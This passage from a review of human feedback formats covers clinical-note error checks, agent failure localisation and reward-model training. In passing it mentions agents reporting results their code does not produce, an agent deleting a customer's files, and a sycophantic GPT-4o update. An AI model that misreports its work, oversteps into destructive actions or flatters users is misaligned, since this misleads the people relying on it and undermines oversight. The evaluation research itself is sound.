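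A test with planted errors provides better evidence about recall. The researchers changed 50 clauses, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation, and mixed them with 50 unchanged ones. People judged 93% of the clauses correctly. Even if every mistake was a missed error, they found an average of at least 43 of the 50 changed clauses, a recall of at least 86%. That compares well with the translation raters who had to decide for themselves which passages to mark.

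However, conditions were favourable because the raters could check each clause against the source. Half the clauses were also wrong, which gave the raters good reason to stay alert. In an ordinary evaluation, a rater might read hundreds of correct clauses before reaching a wrong one. Judging each clause also took a median of 41 seconds, and at that rate 40 clauses would take about 27 minutes.

To save time, raters can judge a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores ranked summaries much as the full scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89. But Krishna and colleagues warn that this may work poorly for summaries with very few errors. If a summary has only one error, a rater has a 50% chance of not being shown it. Giving three raters different random halves, as the researchers did, reduces the chance that none of them is shown the error to 0.5³ = 12.5%. Developers looking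 for rare harms should therefore give raters different halves.

### Clinical notes, sentence by sentence

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) judged small units of text and graded the harm separately. They had GPT-4 write 450 clinical notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Fifty doctors took part in the checking, and two clinicians reviewed each note, marking every sentence that the transcript did not support as a hallucination. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

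To find omissions, the clinicians also went through the transcript and marked every clinically relevant sentence that was missing from the note. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to identify, so this step is worthwhile.

The clinicians called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment:

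| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |

The notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, although, as Asgari and colleagues emphasize, a given hallucination was more likely than a given omission to be major. An evaluator who checked only whether the sentences in the notes were true would have missed most of the major errors.

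The rate also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per note. Major hallucinations occurred in 0.65% of sentences, or about one for every five notes. A report should give both figures, because a doctor who signs the notes needs to know how often a note is unsafe, while a developer may find sentence-level results more useful for fixing the problem.

The researchers then graded major errors on a five-level scale from minor to catastrophic, based on the severity of the possible injury and the number of patients affected. Averaging such grades can hide the most harmful errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, reports that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but this doesn't show how harmful the worst error could be. Counting the errors at each level of harm is therefore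 safer.

Even careful sentence-level checking can't make up for a small sample. Asgari and colleagues compared prompts on the same 25 consultations and found that one change reduced major hallucinations from 4 to 1, which they describe as a 75% reduction. If each of the five errors was equally likely to come from either prompt, a split at least that uneven would happen 37.5% of the time. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is much harder to explain by chance.

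All these figures count only errors that the clinicians noticed. Clinicians' time is also expensive, which makes it hard to repeat the exercise for every new model. In *OmitEHR* (2026), GPT-5-mini labels each sentence of a patient's hospital notes by whether a clinician's summary of the stay reflects it. Two clinicians independently labelled 300 sentences to check the method. This uses the experts' time efficiently, but 300 sentences from 15 hospital stays may include few examples of any particular dangerous omission.

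### Where an agent went wrong

Mistakes are harder to locate in the work of AI agents. An agent that fixes software may take 60 steps, and an early misunderstanding may not cause a visible error until much later. Evaluators often ask a person or a model to read the record and mark the first mistake. Developers can also use judgments of individual steps to train models.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such marks in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted a coding agent many times from different points in each of 47 failed attempts and measured how often it went on to succeed. The decisive step is the one where the chance of success falls most. Four AI judges marked the first mistake in every attempt, and one person with a software background did so for 30 of them.

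| Position of the mark | AI judges | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decisive drop | 67 | 3 |
| At the decisive drop | 7 | 2 |
| After it, but before the attempt was practically lost | 45 | 8 |
| After the attempt was practically lost | 43 | 10 |
| No mistake marked | 26 | 7 |

Of the judges' 162 marks, 81% came after the decisive drop or at a step where the chance of success did not fall. For the human annotator, it was 83%. In one attempt, the agent's chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to zero when it ran a file search that led it to the wrong part of the program. A search looks harmless, so a reader is more likely to mark the faulty edit that follows it.

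The judges and the human differed more on false alarms. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful attempts, while the human did so in only 1 of 10. There was only one human annotator, so it's unclear how well this would hold for other people.

The marks may still accurately describe what the agent did, since a step can contain a real mistake that the agent usually recovers from or that comes too late to matter. Asking for a single location may also be the wrong approach, because in 30 of the 47 attempts the chance of success declined over several steps with no single large drop. Even the restart method identified the exact decisive step in only 28% of simulated repetitions, so Shen and colleagues are more confident about the point after which success was very unlikely.

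The right location also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the goal is to help the agent succeed, it makes sense to find the point where it started to go wrong. Restarting at a point chosen from the measured chances raised expected success from 44% to 57%, whereas restarting at the judges' marks gave slightly lower expected success than never restarting. But if an agent deletes a customer's files, the deletion is the harm, and a rater who marks that step has found the most important part of the record. A form could have raters mark the harmful action and its likely cause separately.

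Raters also need to see more than the agent's account of its work. An agent may report a result that its own code doesn't produce, which nobody can detect from the report alone. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied 800 attempts at scientific research and had three experts label failures in 50 of them. An AI judge that saw only the transcript found 63.5% of the failure patterns the experts had marked, and 70.2% of its findings matched theirs. A judge that could also open the code, data and logs found 80.7% of the patterns, and 85.4% of its findings matched. The second judge also had more detailed instructions and could run code, so the additional files may not explain the whole improvement.

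### Failures that users don't report

A developer can also wait for users to complain. This costs almost nothing and covers far more conversations than any group of raters could read, but users can only report failures they notice.

For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. It labelled about 63% of them as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The user's reaction made the failure clearly visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. In one common type of invisible failure, the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it, as someone might with the 8,000 mg limit.

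The 79% figure needs some care, partly because users sent only one message in 63% of the conversations and so had no later chance to complain. Among conversations with several user messages, only 50% of failures were invisible. The most common type of invisible failure was a conversation that ended abruptly, but some of those users may have left because they had what they needed.

The labels also come from a model rather than from people. When two models read the conversations directly, their agreement on whether and how each conversation failed had a kappa of 0.62. Kappa rose to 0.84 when they judged from a shared report of warning signs instead. The report may have made their judgments more accurate, but two judges who rely on the same summary will also tend to make the same mistakes.

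Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the original one-message prompts to newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell considerably, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which is unsurprising because no users were there to reply to the new answers. To estimate how many failures users report now, a developer would have to draw a random sample of recent conversations, have experts check the answers, and count how many of the users who got wrong answers had complained.

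## Training reward models on different kinds of feedback

During training, a language model may write hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than developers could pay people to read. Developers therefore train a reward model on a smaller set of human judgments and use it to score the rest, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. If the rating form has no place to record a wrong dose, the reward model is unlikely to learn to penalize one. The format also affects how easily the reward model can learn which words caused a bad rating.

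### Turning forms into training signals

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the data. For overall scores, the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted score and the rater's. For pairwise preferences, most developers start from the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r is the reward model's score for an answer and σ is the logistic function. The loss is small when the chosen answer already scores much higher than the rejected one.

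Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to the friendly flu answer A, which contains the 8,000 mg error, and 1.0 to the stiffer but correct answer B. A careful rater chooses B. The reward model gave that choice a probability of σ(−0.5) ≈ 38%, so the loss is −log 0.38 ≈ 0.97. Training then pushes B's score up and A's score down, each with a gradient of magnitude 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

This calculation doesn't single out the dose. The push applies to the whole answer, so it also penalizes A's friendly tone, length and layout. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of an output deserves the reward or the blame. With preferences, a reward model can solve it only by comparing many pairs. Suppose that in 1% of 10,000 pairs, only the friendlier answer has the wrong dose, and one rater in five notices. With the win rates from the earlier example, the error changes about 11 votes. Tone and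 length differ in nearly every pair, so the reward model gets far more evidence about them.

An overall score has the same weakness, since a 2 out of 5 also applies to the whole answer, but it does preserve the absolute level of quality. If both flu answers recommend 8,000 mg and careful raters give each a 1, the squared loss trains the reward model to predict 1 for both. The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two predicted rewards, so an error that both answers share doesn't affect it.

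### Scores and preferences for the same answers

Comparing these losses fairly requires both kinds of judgment on the same answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two responses to each prompt, choose the better one, say how much better it was and explain why. The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better.

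| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

Weighting by strength means multiplying the pairwise loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between scores and preferences matters little if the loss uses everything the raters recorded.

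That conclusion holds for ranking, but RewardBench can't measure the main advantage of training on scores because it only tests whether a reward model rates the better of two responses higher. The reward model trained on helpfulness scores usually predicts a value between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer below a threshold. The best preference-trained model's outputs ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and they only make sense in comparison with its outputs for other answers to the same prompt.

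Data cleaning may have removed some of the most useful judgments. For each pair, the team kept the three preferences most alike, then dropped the pair if even those three differed widely or roughly cancelled out. Weighted kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88, largely because the cleaning removed disagreements. It probably also removed many careless votes, but if one rater in five notices a wrong dose, that rater's vote is likely to look like an outlier.

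### A separate reward for each error type

Fine-grained feedback makes credit assignment easier. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a separate reward model for each of three error types. The relevance model checks each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons, for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. The factuality model checks each sentence for false or unverifiable claims. The completeness model scores the whole answer, because missing information has no location. The language model's total reward is

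total reward = Σ_k w_k × Σ_j R_k(j) − β × drift

where R_k(j) is the score for error type k on segment j, and w_k is the weight of that error type. Drift measures how far the language model has moved from the way it wrote before this training, and β sets the penalty for it. In ordinary preference training, the reward arrives once, at the end of the answer. Here each reward arrives at the end of the segment it judges.

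The factuality model gives +1 to a sentence without an error and −1 to a sentence with one, and its weight is 0.5. A flu answer with 20 correct sentences gets a factuality score of 20 × 0.5 = 10. If one of those sentences gives the wrong dose instead, the score is 19 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 9. The total hardly changes, but the penalty falls on the sentence that contains the error.

The formula has weaknesses too. It deducts as much for a wrong date as for a lethal dose, because the scores don't include severity. Adding two true sentences would also make up for the lost point.

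An experiment on toxic language isolates the benefit of placing rewards precisely. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector as the reward model. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. If T_0 is the toxicity score before the first sentence and T_n is the score after the last, the sentence rewards add up to

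(T_0 − T_1) + (T_1 − T_2) + … + (T_(n−1) − T_n) = T_0 − T_n

Both versions therefore reward the same final text equally, apart from a constant. Yet the average toxicity of the worst of four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with a single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. The drift penalty and another training setting also differed, so the placement of the rewards may not explain the whole gap. But both versions used the same detector, so the better result can't come from detecting more toxicity.

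### Error marks against preferences

Wu and colleagues also compared two kinds of feedback, error marks and preferences, for training T5-large, a small language model, to answer questions from supplied passages. Raters marked the errors in one answer to each question. Raters from the same group also compared four other answers to each question, which gave six pairs. Each task took about six minutes per question.

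Raters then evaluated the trained models on 200 test questions. The model trained on error marks made fewer errors of all three types than the one trained on preferences. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Preference training reduced factual errors but increased irrelevance and repetition.

When raters judged overall quality, they preferred the answer from error-mark training in 61 cases (30.5%) and the one from preference training in 49 (24.5%). A gap at least that large would happen by chance about 30% of the time, so the evidence that people prefer answers from error-mark training is weaker than the evidence that error marks reduce the errors they target.

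Some of the difference may be due to the reward models' accuracy. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the preference model picked the answer raters preferred only 57.2% of the time, not far above chance.

Raters also agreed more on each error type than on preferences, which Wu and colleagues attribute to more concrete definitions. Two raters agreed on 83% of sentence parts for relevance, 92% of sentences for factual errors and 85% of answers for completeness. These figures are not corrected for chance. Raters marked about 75% of answers as incomplete, so two raters guessing at that rate would agree about 63% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The 85% agreement on completeness therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, which is fairly good.

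Annotators often disagreed on exactly where an error started and ended, so the researchers trained on larger units and counted a sentence as faulty if any part of it was marked as a factual error.

Separate rewards also let developers choose which errors matter most. Wu and colleagues changed the relevance weight and kept the others fixed:

| Relevance weight | Answer length | Sentence parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
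|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76% | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 111% | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

The lengths are relative to the middle setting, and the other figures come from the reward models. A higher relevance weight produced shorter answers with less padding but more factual errors, probably because the padding was mostly text copied from the passages, which is usually accurate. A single preference score involves the same trade-off, but with weights that nobody can see or adjust.

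### Rewriting the passages people disliked

Developers can also use marked passages to write better answers and then train on the improvements. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had raters highlight what they liked and disliked in long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The questions were about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. For each highlight, raters ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy" or added their own.

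The dataset contains 277 responses with 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones. Llama rewrote each response by fixing one disliked span at a time, from left to right. Each edit produced a training pair, with the edited version as the winner and the previous version as the loser. The researchers used these pairs to train Llama directly, with losses that resemble the pairwise loss but need no separate reward model.

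Four people compared the trained models on 40 new prompts, and a GPT-4-based judge compared them on 138. The researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, the chess scale that public leaderboards use:

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
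| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The human ratings of 1634 and 1465 imply that the model trained on stepwise edits would beat the one trained on ordinary preferences about 73% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because people made only 263 comparisons among all seven models. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to expected win rates from 51% to 81%. The gap was larger and more certain in the AI judge's ratings.

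The extra annotation added little time. Raters took 455 seconds to mark and compare a pair of responses, and 419 seconds to only compare them. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that raters already have to read closely and think about their reasons when they compare long answers, so recording those reasons adds little work.

Raters agreed moderately on which response was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47), but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. The researchers treat this disagreement as useful variety, because raters didn't have to mark every fault and might accept each other's marks if they saw them. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but each chain of edits used only one rater's marks. If that rater missed an error such as a wrong dose, it would probably stay in every version of the answer, and both responses in each training pair would contain it.

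### The marks or the rewriting?

Most of the gain over ordinary preferences came from the rewriting itself. Pairing each original response with its final rewrite raised the human-judged Elo from 1465 to 1612, which is 147 of the 169 points gained. Training on every step of the rewrite added the other 22 points, a difference that is not statistically significant.

The rewrites depended on human marks, but the experiment can't show how much the marks helped, because it has no condition in which Llama rewrote its answers without marks, or with only an overall score or a short comment. The rewriting prompt also included an instruction to fix any formatting errors at each step, whether or not a rater had marked them.

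The comparison with ordinary preferences has another confound. Two answers sampled from the same model may be similarly mediocre, so choosing between them teaches the model little, while a rewrite is a deliberate attempt at a better answer. Marks on a response could therefore lead to better training pairs even if they are no more informative than a comparison.

A test of written comments provides something close to the missing control. For Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, more than 7,000 people wrote comments on model responses or edited responses to address the comments. The researchers trained one model to write comments and another to edit. They also trained an editing model without comments and applied both editors to answers from a strong Llama-based model:

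| Answers | AlpacaEval (easier prompts) | Arena Hard (harder prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Edited with comments | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Edited without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |

On easier prompts, editing without comments helped more than editing with them. On harder prompts, only editing with comments raised the score, but the margins of error are about 1.5 points, so that difference may also be noise. The editor that saw no comments was still trained on edits that people made in response to comments, so it benefited indirectly from human feedback. Still, these results make it plausible that a good part of the Elo gain came from having a model revise its work. A direct test would give Llama the same responses to rewrite with human marks, with random marks and with none.

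### Written reasons as training data

Training reward models on written comments has produced mixed results so far, even though a comment such as "the daily maximum is double the safe limit" identifies exactly what is wrong and so should make credit assignment easy.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out a rater's reason and then name the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. The team suggests that a model may infer on its own why a response is better more effectively than it can learn from human explanations, but cautions that the dataset is small and the reasons had no fixed structure. Training on only one reason per pair gave a score of 86.1, so the extra reasons from several raters did help.

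Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, got better results by adding reasons to the preference loss instead of making the model state one before each choice:

loss = preference loss − γ × log P(reason | prompt, both answers, choice)

The added term rewards the language model for predicting the reason, and γ sets its weight. On one dataset, a model trained this way beat the starting model about 60% of the time after 3,000 pairs, while ordinary preference training needed about 9,000 pairs to do as well. The model trained with reasons also gave much shorter answers and was slightly more accurate on a trivia test.

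But a language model wrote these reasons, not people. Just and colleagues told the model which answer had won and asked it to explain why, and GPT-4o judged most of the results. A model asked to explain why flu answer A won can praise its clarity even if the answer recommends a dangerous dose. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can make training more efficient, but not that they capture what raters noticed.

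The model also learned faster from general reasons, such as clarity or conciseness, than from detailed ones that pointed to specific content. Just and colleagues think this is because general reasons apply to many examples. Their theoretical argument also supports general reasons, since it implies that reasons reduce the data needed most when H(R|Z) is small, meaning that the choice Z leaves little uncertainty about the reason R. H(R|Z) is large for a reason that names a wrong dose, because nobody could guess that reason from knowing that B won. Reasons may therefore help most with the common qualities that preferences already capture fairly well.

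The content of the detailed reasons still matters. When the researchers shuffled them so that they no longer matched the answers, the model trained on them won less than 1% of comparisons with one trained on the original reasons.

Filtering human feedback before training can remove the comments that report rare errors. The HelpSteer3 and HelpSteer2-Preference teams kept only the three raters who agreed most on how helpful a response was. Wang and colleagues explain that when four raters call a response perfect and a fifth calls it only slightly helpful, the fifth tends to be mistaken. That may be true on average, but the same filter would discard feedback from an expert who was the only rater to notice an overdose in the response.

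### Checking each step in mathematics

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison of coarse and fine labels because a program can check the final answer. An outcome label records only whether that answer is right, while step labels record whether each step of the solution is correct. A model can reach the right answer by making two mistakes that cancel out, and training on outcome labels would then reward both mistakes.

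Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. Training on final answers produced about as many right answers and needed less labelling. But getting correct reasoning as well required either step labels or a reward model whose judgments resembled them. Counting only right answers would not have revealed this benefit of the step labels.

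In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps. They had reward models pick the best of 1,860 attempted solutions to each test problem. The model trained on step labels was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on outcome labels. Their training data differed in more than the type of label, but step labels also did better in a smaller, controlled experiment that used a large reward model in place of human labellers.

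Step labels are not necessary for strong results. DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) for mathematics mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and it reported little success with step-level rewards, partly because steps are hard to define and judge. But rewarding final answers this way requires answers that a program can check. No program can easily check whether an answer about flu is safe, and an overall score for that answer is a much weaker signal than a check of a mathematical result.

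### When finer feedback made things worse

More detailed feedback can also produce a worse reward model. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to predict how satisfied people would be with about 5,000 AI-generated images. The coarse version predicted satisfaction directly, while the fine-grained versions first predicted attributes such as "distorted", "photorealistic" and "funny", or how well the image matched the prompt, and then combined these predictions in a weighted sum.

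The coarse model predicted people's ratings better with the same number of images. Its advantage was larger for the same budget, assuming each extra attribute costs as much to label as an overall rating. But new raters showed no clear preference between the images favoured by the coarse model and those favoured by the fine-grained one. They chose each model's images about 25% of the time and were unsure about the rest.

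The attribute labels came from an AI model, not people, and may have been inaccurate. A weighted sum may also be too simple. The study is therefore weak evidence against human marks, but a second experiment shows a more general problem. Collins and colleagues invented a rule that classified images as good or bad based on three attributes. Fine-grained training beat coarse training when it used those three attributes. Adding more attributes helped little, and using only other attributes made the predictions much worse.

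A reward model of this kind can't use anything that its attributes leave out. If the attributes for a flu answer are clarity, tone and length, no weighting of them will reliably identify a wrong dose. A careful rater's overall score would reflect the error, though it wouldn't show what the error was. It is therefore sensible to keep an overall score alongside the attribute scores.

### Rubrics and written critiques

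Newer reward models often judge answers against explicit criteria. In the simplest case, a person writes a rubric, a model checks each item, and the reward is the share of items the answer meets. This gives the language model more information than a preference alone, but the reward doesn't cover anything the rubric omits. For example, if the rubric has no item about dosage, the language model isn't rewarded for getting the dose right.

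*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lets the user state the criterion. The reward model receives a prompt, two outputs and an instruction such as "prefer the answer with the safer dose". One version scores each output, and another writes a critique first. The scoring version matched the human label on 73.7% of pairs when raters had picked a winner, and on 65.4% when ties were also possible. The flexibility helps once someone has thought of the criterion, but GPT-4o wrote the criteria in the team's own training data, so that data is unlikely to cover a failure that GPT-4o produced no criterion for.

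A written critique, like a rater's comment, makes claims about the answer that a developer can check, even if something else determined the score.

Rubrics can also help people judge reward models. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), legal annotators wrote rubrics for Chinese legal tasks, and the researchers used automatic scoring to select pairs of responses with clearly different scores. People then checked the pairs against the rubrics, and the researchers kept only those where people agreed with the automatic result. This removes mistaken labels, but it could also remove a pair in which a person noticed a serious fault that the rubric missed.

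On the remaining 1,331 pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly 86.9% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the best specially trained reward model. Huang and colleagues conclude that general models are currently the more reliable legal judges. Size probably explains much of this gap. The best reward models had 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, scored only 75.7%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy to 91.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 77.8% to 86.1%.

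Converting detailed labels into preferences can lose failures that the labels recorded. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had a model label 2,400 legal answers for faithfulness to the sources, correctness, completeness and whether they attempted an answer at all. They then compared answers to the same question and discarded ties. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 became training or test pairs. If two answers made the same kinds of error, the labels recorded both failures, but the reward model learned nothing from comparing them. Training on the original labels as well would have avoided this loss.

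The pairs could also teach a reward model to favour short answers without checking the sources. When the sources don't contain the answer, the right response is to decline, and refusals are usually short. Franzone and colleagues found that balancing response lengths substantially improved legal evaluation. The best configuration, which also used general data about staying faithful to sources, improved accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points over the untrained model.

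### Better training doesn't prove better detection

One kind of feedback can train a better model than another even if its raters did not catch more failures. In the toxicity experiment, the same detector produced different results depending on when the rewards arrived. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, the rewriting may explain much of the improvement. Feedback that records more of what raters noticed can also produce worse results, as written reasons did compared with plain choices in HelpSteer2-Preference.

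The usual tests also miss the kinds of failures that raters missed in the training data. If raters prefer confident answers and overlook the errors in them, they will reward confidence both during training and when they compare the finished models. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update similarly did well on measures of user preference.

Training can make a failure more common if the labels don't record it. Suppose 6% of confident answers about flu and 2% of cautious ones contain a wrong dose, and the language model writes equal numbers of each, so its error rate is 4%. If raters reward confidence and never notice the doses, training might raise the share of confident answers to 90%. The error rate would then rise to 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 2% = 5.6%.

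Wu and colleagues observed something similar when they removed one reward model at a time:

| Training | Sentence parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.4% | 73.5% |
| All three reward models | 51.6% | 82.5% |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% |

The language model copied long stretches of the passages when it was trained without the relevance reward. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly but made more things up. Asked what it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012, it answered $2 billion, the estimated cost of the entire disaster. This version had the highest relevance score, so an evaluation that measured only relevance would have ranked the least factual model first.

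Researchers could separate detection from training by first measuring what share of planted errors raters catch with each format. They could then train a model on each set of labels and have experts check its answers for every kind of planted error, including those the raters missed.
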